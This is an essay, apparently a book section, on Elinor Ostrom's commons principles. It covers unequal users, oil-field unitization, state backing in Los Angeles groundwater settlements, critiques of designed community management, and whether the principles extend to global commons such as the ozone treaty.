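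The small farmers could also pay him to accept equal shares. Together they would gain 72 units, so they could cover the 50 he loses and still come out 22 ahead. But they would have to agree on who pays, and he would have to believe that they would keep paying. They could instead outvote him, but then they would have to enforce the rule against the most powerful man on the canal. Ostrom points out that a ruling coalition that has to enforce its own rules saves money if the others also benefit from them, whereas one that can rely on outside authorities has less reason to be generous.

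### Unequal players in the laboratory

The players in the original Indiana experiments were identical, so once they had worked out that 36 tokens was the best total, they could divide it equally. In *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas* (1994), Hackett, Schlager and Walker tested what happens when players differ in size by giving half of them three times as many tokens as the others.

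This creates a dispute even when everyone agrees on the total. If four large and four small players want to invest 36 tokens between them in the original game, equal shares would be 4.5 tokens each. Shares in proportion to the tokens they hold would be 6.75 for each large player and 2.25 for each small one. At that total, every token invested earns 9 cents more than it would in the safe market. Each player therefore gains about 41 cents under the equal rule, while under the proportional rule a large player gains about 61 cents and a small one about 20.

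Players who could talk nevertheless settled on rules that brought the group close to the maximum. Ostrom took this as evidence that users can cope with inequality, and noted that groups that cope with it in the field tend to divide benefits and duties by the same formula. The experiment is good evidence about unequal size, but it left out other kinds of inequality. The players all wanted the same thing, and none had a better outside option than the others.

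### Oil companies that could not agree

Oil fields are a harder test because their users often disagree about what each stands to lose. In much of the United States, landowners also own the right to drill beneath their land. An oil reservoir may extend under thousands of acres, while the original land parcels were usually 160 to 320 acres. Oil flows underground, so each company has a reason to pump it out before its neighbours do. As a result, the companies drill too many wells and leave much of the oil behind.

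The obvious remedy is unitization, in which one company operates the whole field and all the companies share the profits. It saves drilling costs and can recover two to five times as much oil as unregulated pumping. The companies have engineers and lawyers, and courts will enforce the contract. Yet Libecap and Wiggins, in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (1985), reported that in 1975 only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's came from fields run entirely as units.

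Steven Wiggins and Libecap studied negotiations over seven fields to find the reason. Some parts of a reservoir are much more productive than others, and each company knew more about its own part than its rivals did, so the companies disagreed about what share each deserved. Agreement was much less likely on fields where productivity varied more, and companies less certain of their own prospects waited longer to join.

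Private data can block a profitable deal. Suppose two companies share a field that will earn 100 million dollars if they race and 150 million if they cooperate. If one expects 60 million from racing and the other 40 million, many divisions of the 150 million suit both. But if each has private data that look promising, one may expect 85 million and the other 70 million. Together they want 155 million, so no division satisfies both, and they give up the extra 50 million. Each also has reason to exaggerate its estimate, since the other can't check it. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory experiment modelled on these negotiations, also linked imperfect information to the failure of such contracts.

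Timing made a difference. On federal land in Wyoming, companies had to form a unit before they explored, when nobody yet knew who had the best spot. *Contracting and the Commons* reports that this policy worked better than those of Oklahoma and Texas, where companies could form units only after they had developed a field. By then some companies knew they would do well in a race, and they opposed both the contract and any regulation that would replace it. Wyoming's federal rule was also compulsory, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

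Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, offer a rival explanation. A unit contract cannot cover everything that may happen over the life of a field, and owners who can block one another's decisions may waste the resource in a different way. Some companies may therefore have been right to stay out. The Prudhoe Bay field in Alaska shows this danger. Its owners formed a unit, but their shares of the oil differed from their shares of the gas. The gas pushes the oil towards the wells, so companies with more oil wanted to leave the gas in the ground or pump it back, while companies with more gas wanted to sell it. If each company had held the same percentage of both, all of them would have wanted to maximize the value of the whole field.

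Small numbers helped in the oil industry. Libecap and Wiggins found that a few large companies on a field could agree quickly, but large companies were reluctant to cut back if many small ones would keep pumping. But similarity among producers can matter more than their number. During the New Deal of the 1930s, millions of American farmers with similar costs managed to keep government policies that held up their prices, while industrial firms with differing costs had much less success.

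A few large and unequal members, such as oil companies or AI developers, can easily arrange talks but find it hard to reach agreement. If one of a hundred equal users refuses to join, the rest still control 99 percent of the use, but if one of four refuses, a quarter is outside the agreement, so every member of a small group can hold out for better terms. Their best chance of agreeing may come early, before any of them knows who is ahead.

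## Does self-government need a state behind it?

Oil companies on federal land in Wyoming shared their fields because a federal rule required it, and even companies that chose to pool a field relied on courts to enforce the contract. *States, social capital and cooperation* (Anthony and Campbell, 2011) points out that the state also appears often in the case studies of *Governing the Commons*, although the book's theory hardly mentions it and treats it mainly as a predator in search of revenue. Two of Ostrom's eight principles also concern authorities outside the group. Even so, admirers often cite her villages as proof that communities can manage a commons without a state.

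### What principles 7 and 8 require

Principle 7 requires officials not to challenge the users' right to make rules, but it does not require them to help. Fishers can then decide who may fish in a bay, and with what gear, without setting up a formal body. Some of Ostrom's own cases needed more. At Mawelle, the law already limited the number of nets, and the fishers suffered because officials did not enforce it. Anthony and Campbell say that collective management of fisheries in Turkey and Nova Scotia failed because the state would not enforce the users' rules. In all three places, a government could have satisfied principle 7 by staying out of the way, but that would not have saved the fisheries.

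Principle 8 calls for nested enterprises, meaning governance in layers, because problems differ from one level to the next. Ostrom warns that rules at one level without rules at the others make an incomplete system that may not last. Farmers in eastern Spain have three or four levels of organisation of their own, which sit inside local, regional and national government. Cox and colleagues therefore distinguish nesting among user groups from nesting inside government jurisdictions. *Irrigation and flood control in post–World War II Japan* describes an example of nesting among user groups, in which one association looked after each set of branch canals, while a single association controlled the main canal and divided the water between upstream and downstream users. Only nesting inside government needs a state, but the statistical test that found a weak link between nesting and success did not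 separate the two kinds of nesting.

Polycentric governance is a broader idea, which Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, whose many overlapping cities and agencies critics considered chaotic. They called an area polycentric if it had many formally independent centres of decision. How far these centres worked as a system was a question for research, and depended on how far they took account of one another as competitors, made contracts and cooperated, or turned to "central mechanisms" to resolve conflicts. A court is one such mechanism, so polycentric governance does not mean governance without a state. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments and found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But all of those departments operated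 under the same state law and courts.

### The pumping race under Los Angeles

It is easier to separate what users did from what public authority supplied in the groundwater basins under Los Angeles than in the old villages, because Ostrom studied the basins while people were still making the rules. The basins are layers of sand and gravel that store water cheaply. If people pump out more water than rain and rivers replace, the water level falls, and near the coast seawater moves in and ruins the wells. Ostrom estimated that replacing the storage in West Basin alone with water towers would cost about $3 billion.

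California law encouraged overuse. Landowners had a claim to the water under their land, but cities and water companies could take any surplus. They could also gain a superior right to water that was not surplus by openly taking it for five years. Nobody knew whether there was a surplus until a court ruled on it. Landowners who sued too early would get nothing, but if they waited too long they would already have lost their right. Lawyers therefore told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping later.

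In the inland Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as all the other producers combined. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut, failed, and in 1937 took the others to court. The court asked a state agency to measure the basin, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. Producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), but the basin could safely yield only 21,900.

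Before the lawsuit, the race continued if the parties failed to agree, but now a judge would decide who had to cut back. In Ostrom's rounded example, the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and the cities and companies 18,000, and together they have to come down to 22,000. The landowners would get only 4,000 if the judge sided with the cities and companies, who would get only 10,000 if the judge sided with the landowners. A settlement that cut everyone by the same proportion would give the landowners 8,800 and the others 13,200, well above the worst case for either side. If each side were equally likely to win, the cities and companies would average 14,000 from a trial, slightly more than from the settlement, so the risk and expense of a trial must have mattered too.

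Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping proportionally. Having one lawyer represent 16 of them helped. One of the two holdouts signed later. The other, a private water company, never did, but the judge made the agreement binding on it. The judge also appointed a state agency as "watermaster" to check how much everyone pumped, and the users paid two thirds of the cost.

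West Basin, on the coast, was harder. About 500 parties had a stake in it, although 19 of them pumped 85 percent of the water. The parties included oil companies, farmers, water companies and cities, so some of the users were themselves governments. *Public Entrepreneurship*, Ostrom's 1965 doctoral dissertation, traces what they did from 1945 on.

| Task | What the users did | What public authority supplied |
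| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out | Coastal cities arranged a study of their salty wells, and the main pumpers formed an association | Federal and county agencies worked on the study |
| Finding other water | The association campaigned for a district to import water | Voters approved the district in 1947, and Colorado River water arrived in 1949 |
| Dividing the basin | Two companies and a city sued, and a committee of users negotiated the cuts | A state agency measured the basin, and the court made the users' agreement binding |
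| Watching | Users traded pumping rights through an exchange pool | A state agency acted as watermaster and reported violations to the court |
| Keeping out the sea | Users pressed for a line of wells that would inject fresh water along the coast | The state paid $750,000 for a one-mile trial |
| Paying for it | Users helped draft a law on replenishment districts and negotiated the boundaries of their own | The legislature passed the law in 1955, and the district formed in 1959 could tax pumping |

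County and state engineers knew about the salt water in the early 1940s, but they had power only to investigate and report. The users took the matter to court themselves. They were also wary of too much government. When a bill to pay for the barrier came to include extensive control by a state department, nobody in West Basin applied for the money.

The users agreed to a much smaller cut than the state's experts advised. In 1952 the state agency reported that the safe yield was 30,000 acre-feet a year, while pumping had reached 90,000. Most large producers refused to cut by two thirds. In 1955, 46 producers agreed to cut by a quarter, and the final judgment of 1961 gave 99 parties rights to 64,000 acre-feet, more than twice the safe yield. The salt water kept advancing, though more slowly. Imported water made even this cut bearable. Between 1945 and 1963, West Basin's total water use doubled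 to about 255,000 acre-feet a year, but pumping fell by about a fifth because imports supplied 196,000 acre-feet. Ostrom concluded that the programme had met its physical goals but was not economically efficient, since pumpers still did not bear the full cost of the water they took.

The inland city of Hawthorne believed its wells were safe and refused to sign the agreement for years. One major holdout could have offset much of the other producers' sacrifice, as the two outsiders did in the laboratory game. The court prevented this by including Hawthorne in the judgment, and higher courts rejected the city's appeal. Blomquist (2016), in *History and Role of Groundwater Adjudications in Southern California*, quotes a 1936 ruling that lets California courts enforce a solution "regardless of whether the parties agree". Ostrom stresses that the participants used public arenas to impose limits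 on themselves. This fairly describes the producers who signed, but the court imposed the limits on Hawthorne.

 

A court does not guarantee a settlement. In the Mojave basin, users drafted an agreement in 1970, but the water agency dropped its suit in 1975 and the agreement never took effect. Another case in Blomquist's chronology, in the San Fernando Valley, took 24 years. Settlements can also be hard to update. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Los Angeles Basin Groundwater Adjudication Summary* (2014) reports that the West Basin judgment did not provide for storing extra water, which made 120,000 acre-feet of empty space difficult to use. However, the courts kept jurisdiction over these cases, so users could return to have the terms changed.

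Courts still overrule holdouts in this way. In the Las Posas Valley, northwest of Los Angeles, several landowners and two water companies opposed a settlement among the other users. According to JD Supra's *Second District Court of Appeal Affirms Judgment*, the trial judge adopted it anyway in 2023, and an appeals court ruled on the case in March 2026.

Farmers in northern New Mexico needed courts for a narrower purpose, to settle disputes between their irrigation communities, called acequias. Each acequia set its own rules for sharing water among its members. In the Taos Valley, a member's share normally depends on how much land they own, but in a drought the rule changes so that everyone gets enough to survive. The farmers have long used outside courts, under several national regimes. Cox and colleagues report that some of today's water-sharing agreements between communities are based on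 settlements that territorial courts helped reach more than a century ago.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists say that people bargain in the "shadow of hierarchy" when they know that an authority may impose a solution if they fail to agree. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, argues that Ostrom never opposed state action and often thought it necessary for complex problems. She identifies four things a state can supply:

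- a threat to impose a solution if the users cannot agree on one
- fairly neutral information, since each side tends to believe the facts that suit it
- a place to negotiate agreements that are cheap to reach and enforceable
- help with monitoring the agreement and punishing those who break it

The Los Angeles basins had all four. Viallon and Nahrath's *How do the commons meet the state?* quotes a later list by Ostrom that has only three. She wrote that larger systems can help local users with information, places to settle conflicts, and backing for local monitoring and penalties. Her list omits the threat, which seems to be the hardest of the four to replace. Users can hire an engineer, form an association and pay a guard, but the pumpers of West Basin could not have forced Hawthorne to stop. Small villages could threaten to ostracise or banish a neighbour, which may explain why they needed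 the state less.

State support need not be coercive. *The Role of State-Reinforced Self-Governance* (Sarker, 2013) examines irrigation in Japan after the Second World War, where a state with ample money, technology and legal authority helped farmers govern themselves instead of giving them orders. This arrangement, which Sarker calls "state-reinforced self-governance", goes well beyond the minimal recognition of principle 7. It depends on a government that is both strong and willing to hold back.

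The threat of government intervention can also lead companies to regulate themselves. Anthony and Campbell describe how American dairy firms formed associations to regulate the fat content of milk when consumers and farmers were angry about dishonest distributors. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry feared heavy federal regulation and set up several bodies to improve safety. In both cases, the firms acted because they expected the government to step in. These examples explain why the firms organised, but they are weaker evidence that the milk or the reactors became any safer.

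### Commons that survived their states

States have also destroyed commons that worked, as when governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over village forests. Even attempts to give power back can do damage. In the 1990s, aid projects in the West African Sahel tried to hand control of resources to rural communities, but Cox and colleagues report that they failed partly because they ignored the communities' existing institutions. Think Like Commoner's *Reimagining State Power* argues that states have had little commitment to the commons except when forced. Its example is the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which recognised some of English commoners' rights after years of armed conflict.

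Some commons are older than the states around them. Törbel's villagers signed their articles in 1483, and the Swiss federal state was founded in 1848. A historian wrote in 1887 that very different political eras had not seriously hindered the farmers' organisation in Murcia. Such cases show that a commons can outlast any particular government and run for centuries with little day-to-day help. But all of these places had rulers of some kind, so the cases do not show that a commons could have lasted without any government.

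Viallon and Nahrath argue that common property could not exist today without legal recognition. Swiss law has codified who may own and use natural resources since the early twentieth century, and the Philippine irrigators incorporated their federation in 1978 because a new water code required it. But states create some of this dependence themselves. A village needs legal title largely because a government could otherwise give its water or land to someone else.

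The evidence suggests that small groups with power over their own members can manage if the state does little more than leave them alone. Larger groups, whose members can ignore one another's disapproval, seem to need an authority that can bind those who refuse to join. If so, self-government among states, including any polycentric scheme for a global resource, lacks something the Los Angeles pumpers had, because no court can impose a settlement on a state that rejects it. Mansbridge accepts this and concludes that problems such as global warming require new institutions to do the state's work internationally, without losing local knowledge and commitment.

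Firms that govern themselves may have the state backing they need, depending on what powers governments hold over them and how governments use those powers. Firms also need permission to cooperate, since antitrust law can treat an agreement among competitors as a cartel. In 1987 the United States government gave its chip makers an antitrust exemption, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half the cost of their research consortium, Sematech, estimated at $1 billion. But the purpose was to help them catch up with Japanese rivals. A government competing with other countries may prefer to use its influence over firms to speed them up.

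## Can commons institutions be designed from principles?

Ostrom's principles describe commons that users had developed themselves, often over centuries. Lasting commons tend to follow these principles, but this does not show that a new commons will last if a government or aid agency designs it to follow them. Critics have questioned that inference, and some also question whether the commons in Ostrom's sample should count as successes.

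### Programmes designed by outsiders

From the early 1980s, conservation agencies and aid donors promoted "community-based natural resource management", which was supposed to protect wildlife, forests or water while benefiting people living nearby. In 2009 the journal *Environmental Conservation* invited papers on how this had worked and received more than 60. Shackleton, Willis and colleagues (2010), in *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management*, report that outsiders had designed the vast majority of the programmes described. Many planners treated consultation as community management, while agency staff kept running the reserve. Relatively few papers showed gains for both nature and local people. Agencies typically evaluated a programme once, after three to ten years, and then left, so the longer-term results are mostly unknown.

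A project can also satisfy a principle only on paper. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom cites the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, whose boundaries are clear on maps and in tourist brochures. In a survey of one farming community in the reserve's buffer zone, almost 80 percent of farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. Morrow and Hull found that many donor projects likewise met principle 1 only formally. They proposed adding to the principle that users must be able to defend the resource against outsiders, which the cattle owners in the Namibian trial could not do.

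Critics sometimes blame the principles too much for this record. Community-based management began about a decade before Ostrom's book, and Shackleton and colleagues complain that planners made too little use of what researchers knew about the conditions for success. A programme whose rules come from outsiders also lacks principle 3 from the start, so its failure is poor evidence against the principles. It does suggest that agencies are unlikely to apply them faithfully. Shackleton and colleagues suspect that doing so would take more time and money than most agencies will commit, and that some agencies do not want to give up control.

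### Ostrom's case against cure-alls

Ostrom herself warned against treating community management as a cure-all. *Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007) defines a panacea as a blueprint for one type of governance that people apply to every environmental problem. Its examples include community property, privatization and government ownership. *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007) argues that a rule's effect depends on what it is combined with.

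Maine's lobster fishery illustrates this. In the 1870s the state banned catching egg-bearing females, but many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway. The state later bought such females from dealers and had a warden punch a hole in each tail, which made the lobster illegal to sell. In 1948 it replaced the hole with a V-shaped notch that lasts for two or three moults. Soon fishers were notching egg-bearing females themselves, throwing them back and refusing to sell any that others had notched. They destroyed the traps of people who did not comply.

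Ostrom thought this worked because lobsters survive being thrown back, keep the mark and mostly stay near the same harbour, and because the fishers had lived in those harbours for generations. On the same coast in the 1980s, fishers from elsewhere stripped the green sea urchins for export before local people noticed much. Communities had similar freedom to make rules in both fisheries, but the people and the market were different. Ostrom compared policies to medical treatments, whose side effects depend on what else the patient is taking, and wanted analysts to diagnose each case before prescribing a policy.

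If so much depends on the combination, a list of eight principles may be of little use. In *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources*, the political scientist Arun Agrawal called drawing up such lists a "flawed and impossibly costly research task". He had found about 30 factors identified as important in major studies. Even if each were either present or absent, there would be more than a billion combinations. Cox and colleagues had 77 cases for testing eleven principles, which can be combined in 2,048 ways.

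Ostrom replied, in her chapter in Ingram and Hong, that many of the factors critics wanted to add affect whether users organise at all, whereas her principles help explain why some of the resulting institutions last. The distinction is fair, but it means the principles offer the least help with starting a commons.

Ostrom wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better name for the principles, and came to recommend using them as questions. For example, the users of a commons would ask who is monitoring and whether those people have the right incentives, instead of checking whether the commons has monitors. However, one of Ostrom's questions is what sanctions "we are authorizing", which presupposes that there will be some.

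### Long meetings in Nkayi

Villagers in Nkayi, a drought-prone district of Zimbabwe, preferred to avoid sanctions altogether. Frances Cleaver's *There's a right way to do it* (1998) describes the official system there, in which every waterpoint was supposed to have its own committee, usually of three women and one man. The committee was meant to hold elections, take minutes and guide villagers in agreeing by-laws, and trainers supplied model by-laws.

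The villagers made most of their important decisions elsewhere. To decide whether to ration a well or collect money for repairs, they called a meeting of all available adults and talked, often at length, until they agreed. They met only when there was a problem, and would not ration a well until it was drying up, even if it dried up at the same time every year. They were reluctant to punish the few people who ignored the rules, because that meant an unpleasant confrontation with a neighbour, so they relied on social and family pressure instead. In *Moral Ecological Rationality, Institutions and the Management of Communal Resources* (1998), a conference paper on the same district, Cleaver adds that some sanctions were supernatural and that "approximate compliance" was good enough.

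Cleaver considered the system "broadly successful" at preserving the water's quantity and quality. One reason may be that people were used to scarcity. They each drew at most 8 to 10 litres a day in the dry season, and not much more even from a fast-flowing borehole. She also thinks people are more likely to keep to a decision they helped make, which reduces the need for penalties.

Cleaver calls the process behind such arrangements "institutional bricolage", in which people piece together something that works from their existing customs, relationships and rules. Cleaver and de Koning (2015), in *Furthering critical institutionalism*, mention a women's savings group that also collects the water fee. They argue that people accept an arrangement when it resembles what they are used to, which gives the savings group an advantage over a newly elected committee. When outsiders introduce a rule,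 villagers may mix it with their own, adjust it to suit them or resist it in the name of tradition. Vorbach, in *Community Governance in Vanuatu through a Critical Institutionalist Lens*, found that communities there adapted some externally introduced water arrangements and rejected others.

Nkayi is a strong case against making villagers set up committees, but it does not contradict the statistics. Cox and colleagues included it in their test of the principles, using the published version of Cleaver's paper, *Moral ecological rationality, institutions and the management of common property resources* (2000). According to the case library compiled by Ratajczyk and Brady, Cox's team classified it as a success. The villagers took part in making decisions, as principle 3 requires. A few communities in that review also succeeded without graduated sanctions, so a well-run commons without formal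 fines is unusual but possible.

In the field, it can be hard to tell bricolage from one of Ostrom's principles. In a Nepalese village in the 1990s, Ostrom saw a penned cow whose owner had ignored a warning about breaking the irrigation rules. The village council gave away the cow's milk until the farmer paid a small fee, and everyone who passed knew whose cow it was. Ostrom counted this as a graduated sanction. It is an equally good example of bricolage, since the villagers made the penalty from things they already had, including their neighbours' interest in whose cow was in the pen.

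*The evolution and importance of 'rules-in-use'* describes five villages in central Malawi that had kept their hand pumps working for more than ten years with improvised rules and minor penalties, although pumps under the standard donor model often fail. But the study included only villages that had succeeded, so it can't show how often improvised rules fail.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an outsider should do. Someone who looked for minutes and by-laws in Nkayi would have missed most of the water management and might have replaced it with something worse. In *Flesh and bones*, Whaley, Cleaver and Mwathunga (2020) therefore propose "working with the grain" to improve community water management in Africa. In *‘Our humanism cannot be captured in the bylaws’*, Chitata, Kemerink-Seyoum and Cleaver (2022) attribute the daily running of a Zimbabwean irrigation scheme to constant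 improvisation, moral beliefs and care for others.

This advice is hard to turn into a plan. Cleaver and de Koning concede that policymakers find such accounts difficult to use, and leave open how far anyone can manage bricolage. The theory is also hard to test, because if villagers may adopt, alter or reject whatever outsiders bring, almost any result is compatible with it.

### Boundaries that move with the rain

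Cleaver and the geographer Matthew Turner, who studied herders in West Africa, also questioned principle 1. They argued that the boundaries of a resource sometimes need to be fluid. People in Nkayi wanted access to several water sources because any one might dry up or break down, and herders have a similar problem with patchy rain.

Suppose two groups of herders each have a pasture that fails one year in five, independently of the other. If they share whenever one pasture fails, and the other can feed both herds for a season, they run out of grazing only when both fail, which is one year in 25 instead of one in five. Droughts often hit neighbours together, so the real gain is smaller. Still, a project that assigned each pasture exclusively to one group would satisfy principle 1 but remove the herders' insurance.

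Ostrom answered that a boundary can be clear without being closed. In her chapter in Ingram and Hong, she cites Maryam Niamir-Fuller's research on African herders, in which each group has priority in its home territory but others may use it seasonally or occasionally. Neighbouring groups jointly manage the zones where their territories overlap. Cox and colleagues' results fit this view, since communities that lacked clear resource boundaries did better than those that lacked clear user boundaries.

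But the reply also makes principle 1 harder to test. Niamir-Fuller describes buffer zones where groups negotiate access case by case. If that counts as a clear boundary, almost every commons that works at all will have one.

### Who gets left out?

Principle 1 requires users to settle who belongs to the group but does not specify whom they should include. In Nkayi, trainers encouraged villagers to feel that they owned their waterpoint. In the dry months some villagers, often committee members, tried to restrict it to people who lived nearby and had helped with the project. Cleaver found that those who lost access were generally poorer households and families on the outskirts. Better management of a waterpoint sometimes made access less fair because the project had succeeded in making the boundary clearer.

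The villagers' own system was not entirely fair either. Women with small children and absent husbands had no time for long meetings, where decisions could go against them. Cleaver and de Koning describe a Zimbabwean village where women related to the dominant family could get the waterpoint rules relaxed. A poor woman there quickly paid fees she could not afford, to protect her access and reputation.

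Critics call it elite capture when powerful members use a shared institution for their own benefit. In Papua New Guinea, a community accepted an ecotourism project for the extra income, but people also used it to restore traditional power relations and secure access to gold. Such cases worry critics of community management because giving control to a community may mean giving it to whoever already dominates that community.

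Ostrom replied that a commons run by an elite lacks principle 3, and that it also lacks principle 2 if the elite takes most of the benefits and bears few of the costs. On this view, elite capture is a failure to apply the principles. That covers an elite that openly makes the rules, but not the poor woman at the waterpoint, who faced the same rules as everyone else and lacked only the connections to bend them. The reply also implies that captured commons should do worse, yet large landowners controlled the village councils that Robert Wade studied in south India, and those councils kept the water flowing.

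Whether such a council is a success depends on how success is measured. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Baggio and colleagues made fairness a condition of success. Nkayi can therefore count as a success in their data while Cleaver calls it "not wholly equitable", without any disagreement about the facts.

Survival is no better as a measure of an institution's success. Cleaver and de Koning describe a water users' association in the Peruvian Andes that does not carry out its water management tasks, yet it has remained influential and its members have found other uses for it.

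In a review of research on the commons, Agrawal (2023) calls for more attention to power and equity and for better evidence about causes. The review also recommends applying what researchers know about effective governance to new kinds of commons, which is more hopeful than Agrawal's 2001 verdict. Anyone who tries this must decide who counts as a user before applying most of the other principles. Custom has usually settled that question in an old village, but the founders of a new commons have to settle it themselves, and the people they leave out may have no say.

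## What changes when a commons is global?

The founders of a village commons can exclude people, but nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere. Some scholars nevertheless expected Ostrom's findings to hold between states. In the 1990s Robert Keohane, a political scientist who studied how governments cooperate, worked with Ostrom and her Indiana colleague Michael McGinnis to compare villages with states. They held that neither has an outside enforcer to rely on and that both can use reciprocity, keeping their promises as long as others do.

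In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, McGinnis and Ostrom gave three reasons for applying the village research to international cooperation: local and global problems are similar in substance, their incentives have the same structure, and a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. The third is a good reason to respect local institutions, but it doesn't show that global ones can work.

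Reciprocity is also harder to target when a commons is global. Farmers on a canal can refuse water to a neighbour who cheats. If a country breaks its promise to cut pollution and the others respond by polluting more, they harm everyone, themselves included. To punish only that country, they have to withhold something else, such as trade.

### Six differences

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) identified several difficulties with governing a global commons, including the number of people involved, their cultural diversity, the links between resources and the accelerating pace of change. There is also only one planet to experiment on. Treaties bind only the governments that accept them, so any government can hold out for better terms.

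*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) gives the fullest comparison of Ostrom's commons with global ones and identifies six differences. Paul Stern, a psychologist at the US National Research Council, built a laboratory game in the 1970s in which commuters chose between driving alone and sharing a car as oil ran out. He doubted that the results would hold outside the laboratory because, unlike a nation of drivers, the players could talk face to face.

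The first two differences are size and numbers. A local forest or watershed covers up to a few thousand square kilometres and has at most a few thousand users, whereas a global commons has millions or billions of users. The third is awareness. Fishers catch fish on purpose and can see that fewer are left, but a driver's exhaust is a by-product of getting to work that has no value to the driver and is easy to ignore.

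The fourth difference is who bears the harm. Herders who overgraze a pasture hurt themselves and their neighbours, so they share an interest in stopping. Much of the harm from climate change falls on people in other countries or later generations, who have no way to reward restraint or punish overuse. The largest users are often companies that can move to another country or another line of business. The fifth difference is that global users do not share a culture or a political system, so they find it harder to agree even on what the problem is. The sixth is that they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

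Some of these differences depend on who counts as a user. Billions of people burn fuel, but fewer than 200 governments sign treaties, and for some pollutants a few companies produce nearly all the supply. Negotiators can therefore sometimes reduce the group to a size comparable to those Ostrom studied, but they have no similar way to include future generations.

### Which principles still apply?

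Stern then asked whether each of Ostrom's principles would apply to a global commons.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | What changes at a global scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | Nobody can draw a line around the climate, although borders still mark where each government can enforce rules |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | The planet's conditions are too varied to list, but rules can suit an important one, such as how long carbon dioxide lasts |
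| 3. Users help make the rules | Yes | The people affected need a say, as well as the users |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Yes | Monitors must be independent of the main users, who have reason to underreport |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | Offenders and victims may live under different legal systems, or in different centuries |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | Yes | The same obstacles apply |
| 7. Right to organise | Yes | Higher authorities should actively help local groups, but may have to stop them from passing costs to others |
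| 8. Nested layers | Yes | The same obstacles apply |

"Yes" here means only that the principle should still help, not that it has helped. Stern acknowledges that global commons offer few successes to learn from, so his list is best read as well-motivated hypotheses.

Principle 7 changes the most. A local government that is free to make its own rules for a global commons may allow its factories to pollute everyone else's air. Households may want to save energy but misjudge which changes save the most, so the freedom to make their own rules does little for them by itself.

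Stern adds four principles. Governments should invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion, plan to revise the rules, and use several types of institution together. Public discussion can change which question scientists study. *Generic Lessons about Risks*, an earlier report by Stern and others, describes a plan to build a soil decontamination plant in Chester, a poor industrial city in Pennsylvania. The planners proposed to measure how much the plant would add to residents' health risks. Residents objected that the city already had several sources of toxic exposure and that adding another was unfair. The analysts eventually measured the cumulative risk around various possible sites.

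Better science also helps only if people believe it. Berge and van Laerhoven summarize an argument by the sociologists Adam Henry and Thomas Dietz that trusting what others will do is different from trusting what they report. A farmer can look at the canal, but someone worried about the ozone layer depends on measurements by strangers. Henry and Dietz expect people to trust information more when it fits what they already believe.

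*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) tests Ostrom's principles on electronic waste. It finds that the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty with 191 parties that restricts trade in hazardous waste, is weak on most of them. Exporters evade its boundaries by labelling broken equipment as used goods. More than half of the parties failed to report comparable statistics in 2013, and the treaty has no body to punish violations. In China and Ghana, officials tried to replace informal scrap workers with expensive modern facilities, which drove the trade underground. Schemes in Brazil and the Netherlands, where the people involved helped set the terms, worked better.

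The labelling problem suggests that boundaries still matter, even if they separate waste from goods instead of users from outsiders. But Zhou and Ianchenko relied on ten articles about e-waste and did not measure how much waste the treaty had prevented. A weak treaty also tends to look weak on every principle, so the case cannot show which gap caused the harm.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best-known success. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the treaty in 1987, and by 2009 every country had ratified it. CFC production fell rapidly.

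*Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) analysed the Montreal Protocol for a project that applied commons theory to large systems, using a database of about 200 variables. The theory would have predicted failure, because ozone-depleting gases are invisible, mix through the whole atmosphere and in some cases last for centuries. The few producers who stood to lose were also well organised, while the many governments involved were divided. In the same project, Forrest Fleischman and colleagues compared the protocol with the Great Barrier Reef, the Rhine, Indonesia's forests and Atlantic tuna.

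The small number of producers helped once the largest, the American chemical company DuPont, changed sides. DuPont had opposed regulation, but its research led to substitutes for CFCs, and a strict treaty would create a market that DuPont would at first dominate. I would not call this self-restraint in Ostrom's sense, and neither do Epstein and colleagues. But it shows that a powerful user's interests can change quickly when it has a substitute to sell.

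Poorer countries had done little to deplete the ozone layer and could not easily afford substitutes for the chemicals responsible. The Montreal Protocol gave them more time to phase out those chemicals and, from the early 1990s, a fund that paid for new technology. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee. Epstein and colleagues count this arrangement as a version of Ostrom's principle 2, since the countries that had caused most of the damage paid most of the cost.

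Members also had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them the targeted penalty that reciprocity alone lacks. Suppose a country saves 10 units by staying out but loses 0.2 for each member that will not trade with it. With 20 members it loses 4, so it stays out. With 100 it loses 20, so it joins, which increases the loss for countries still outside. In effect, the treaty set a boundary around the market because it could not set one around the atmosphere. Stern's "no" to the first principle therefore seems too strong.

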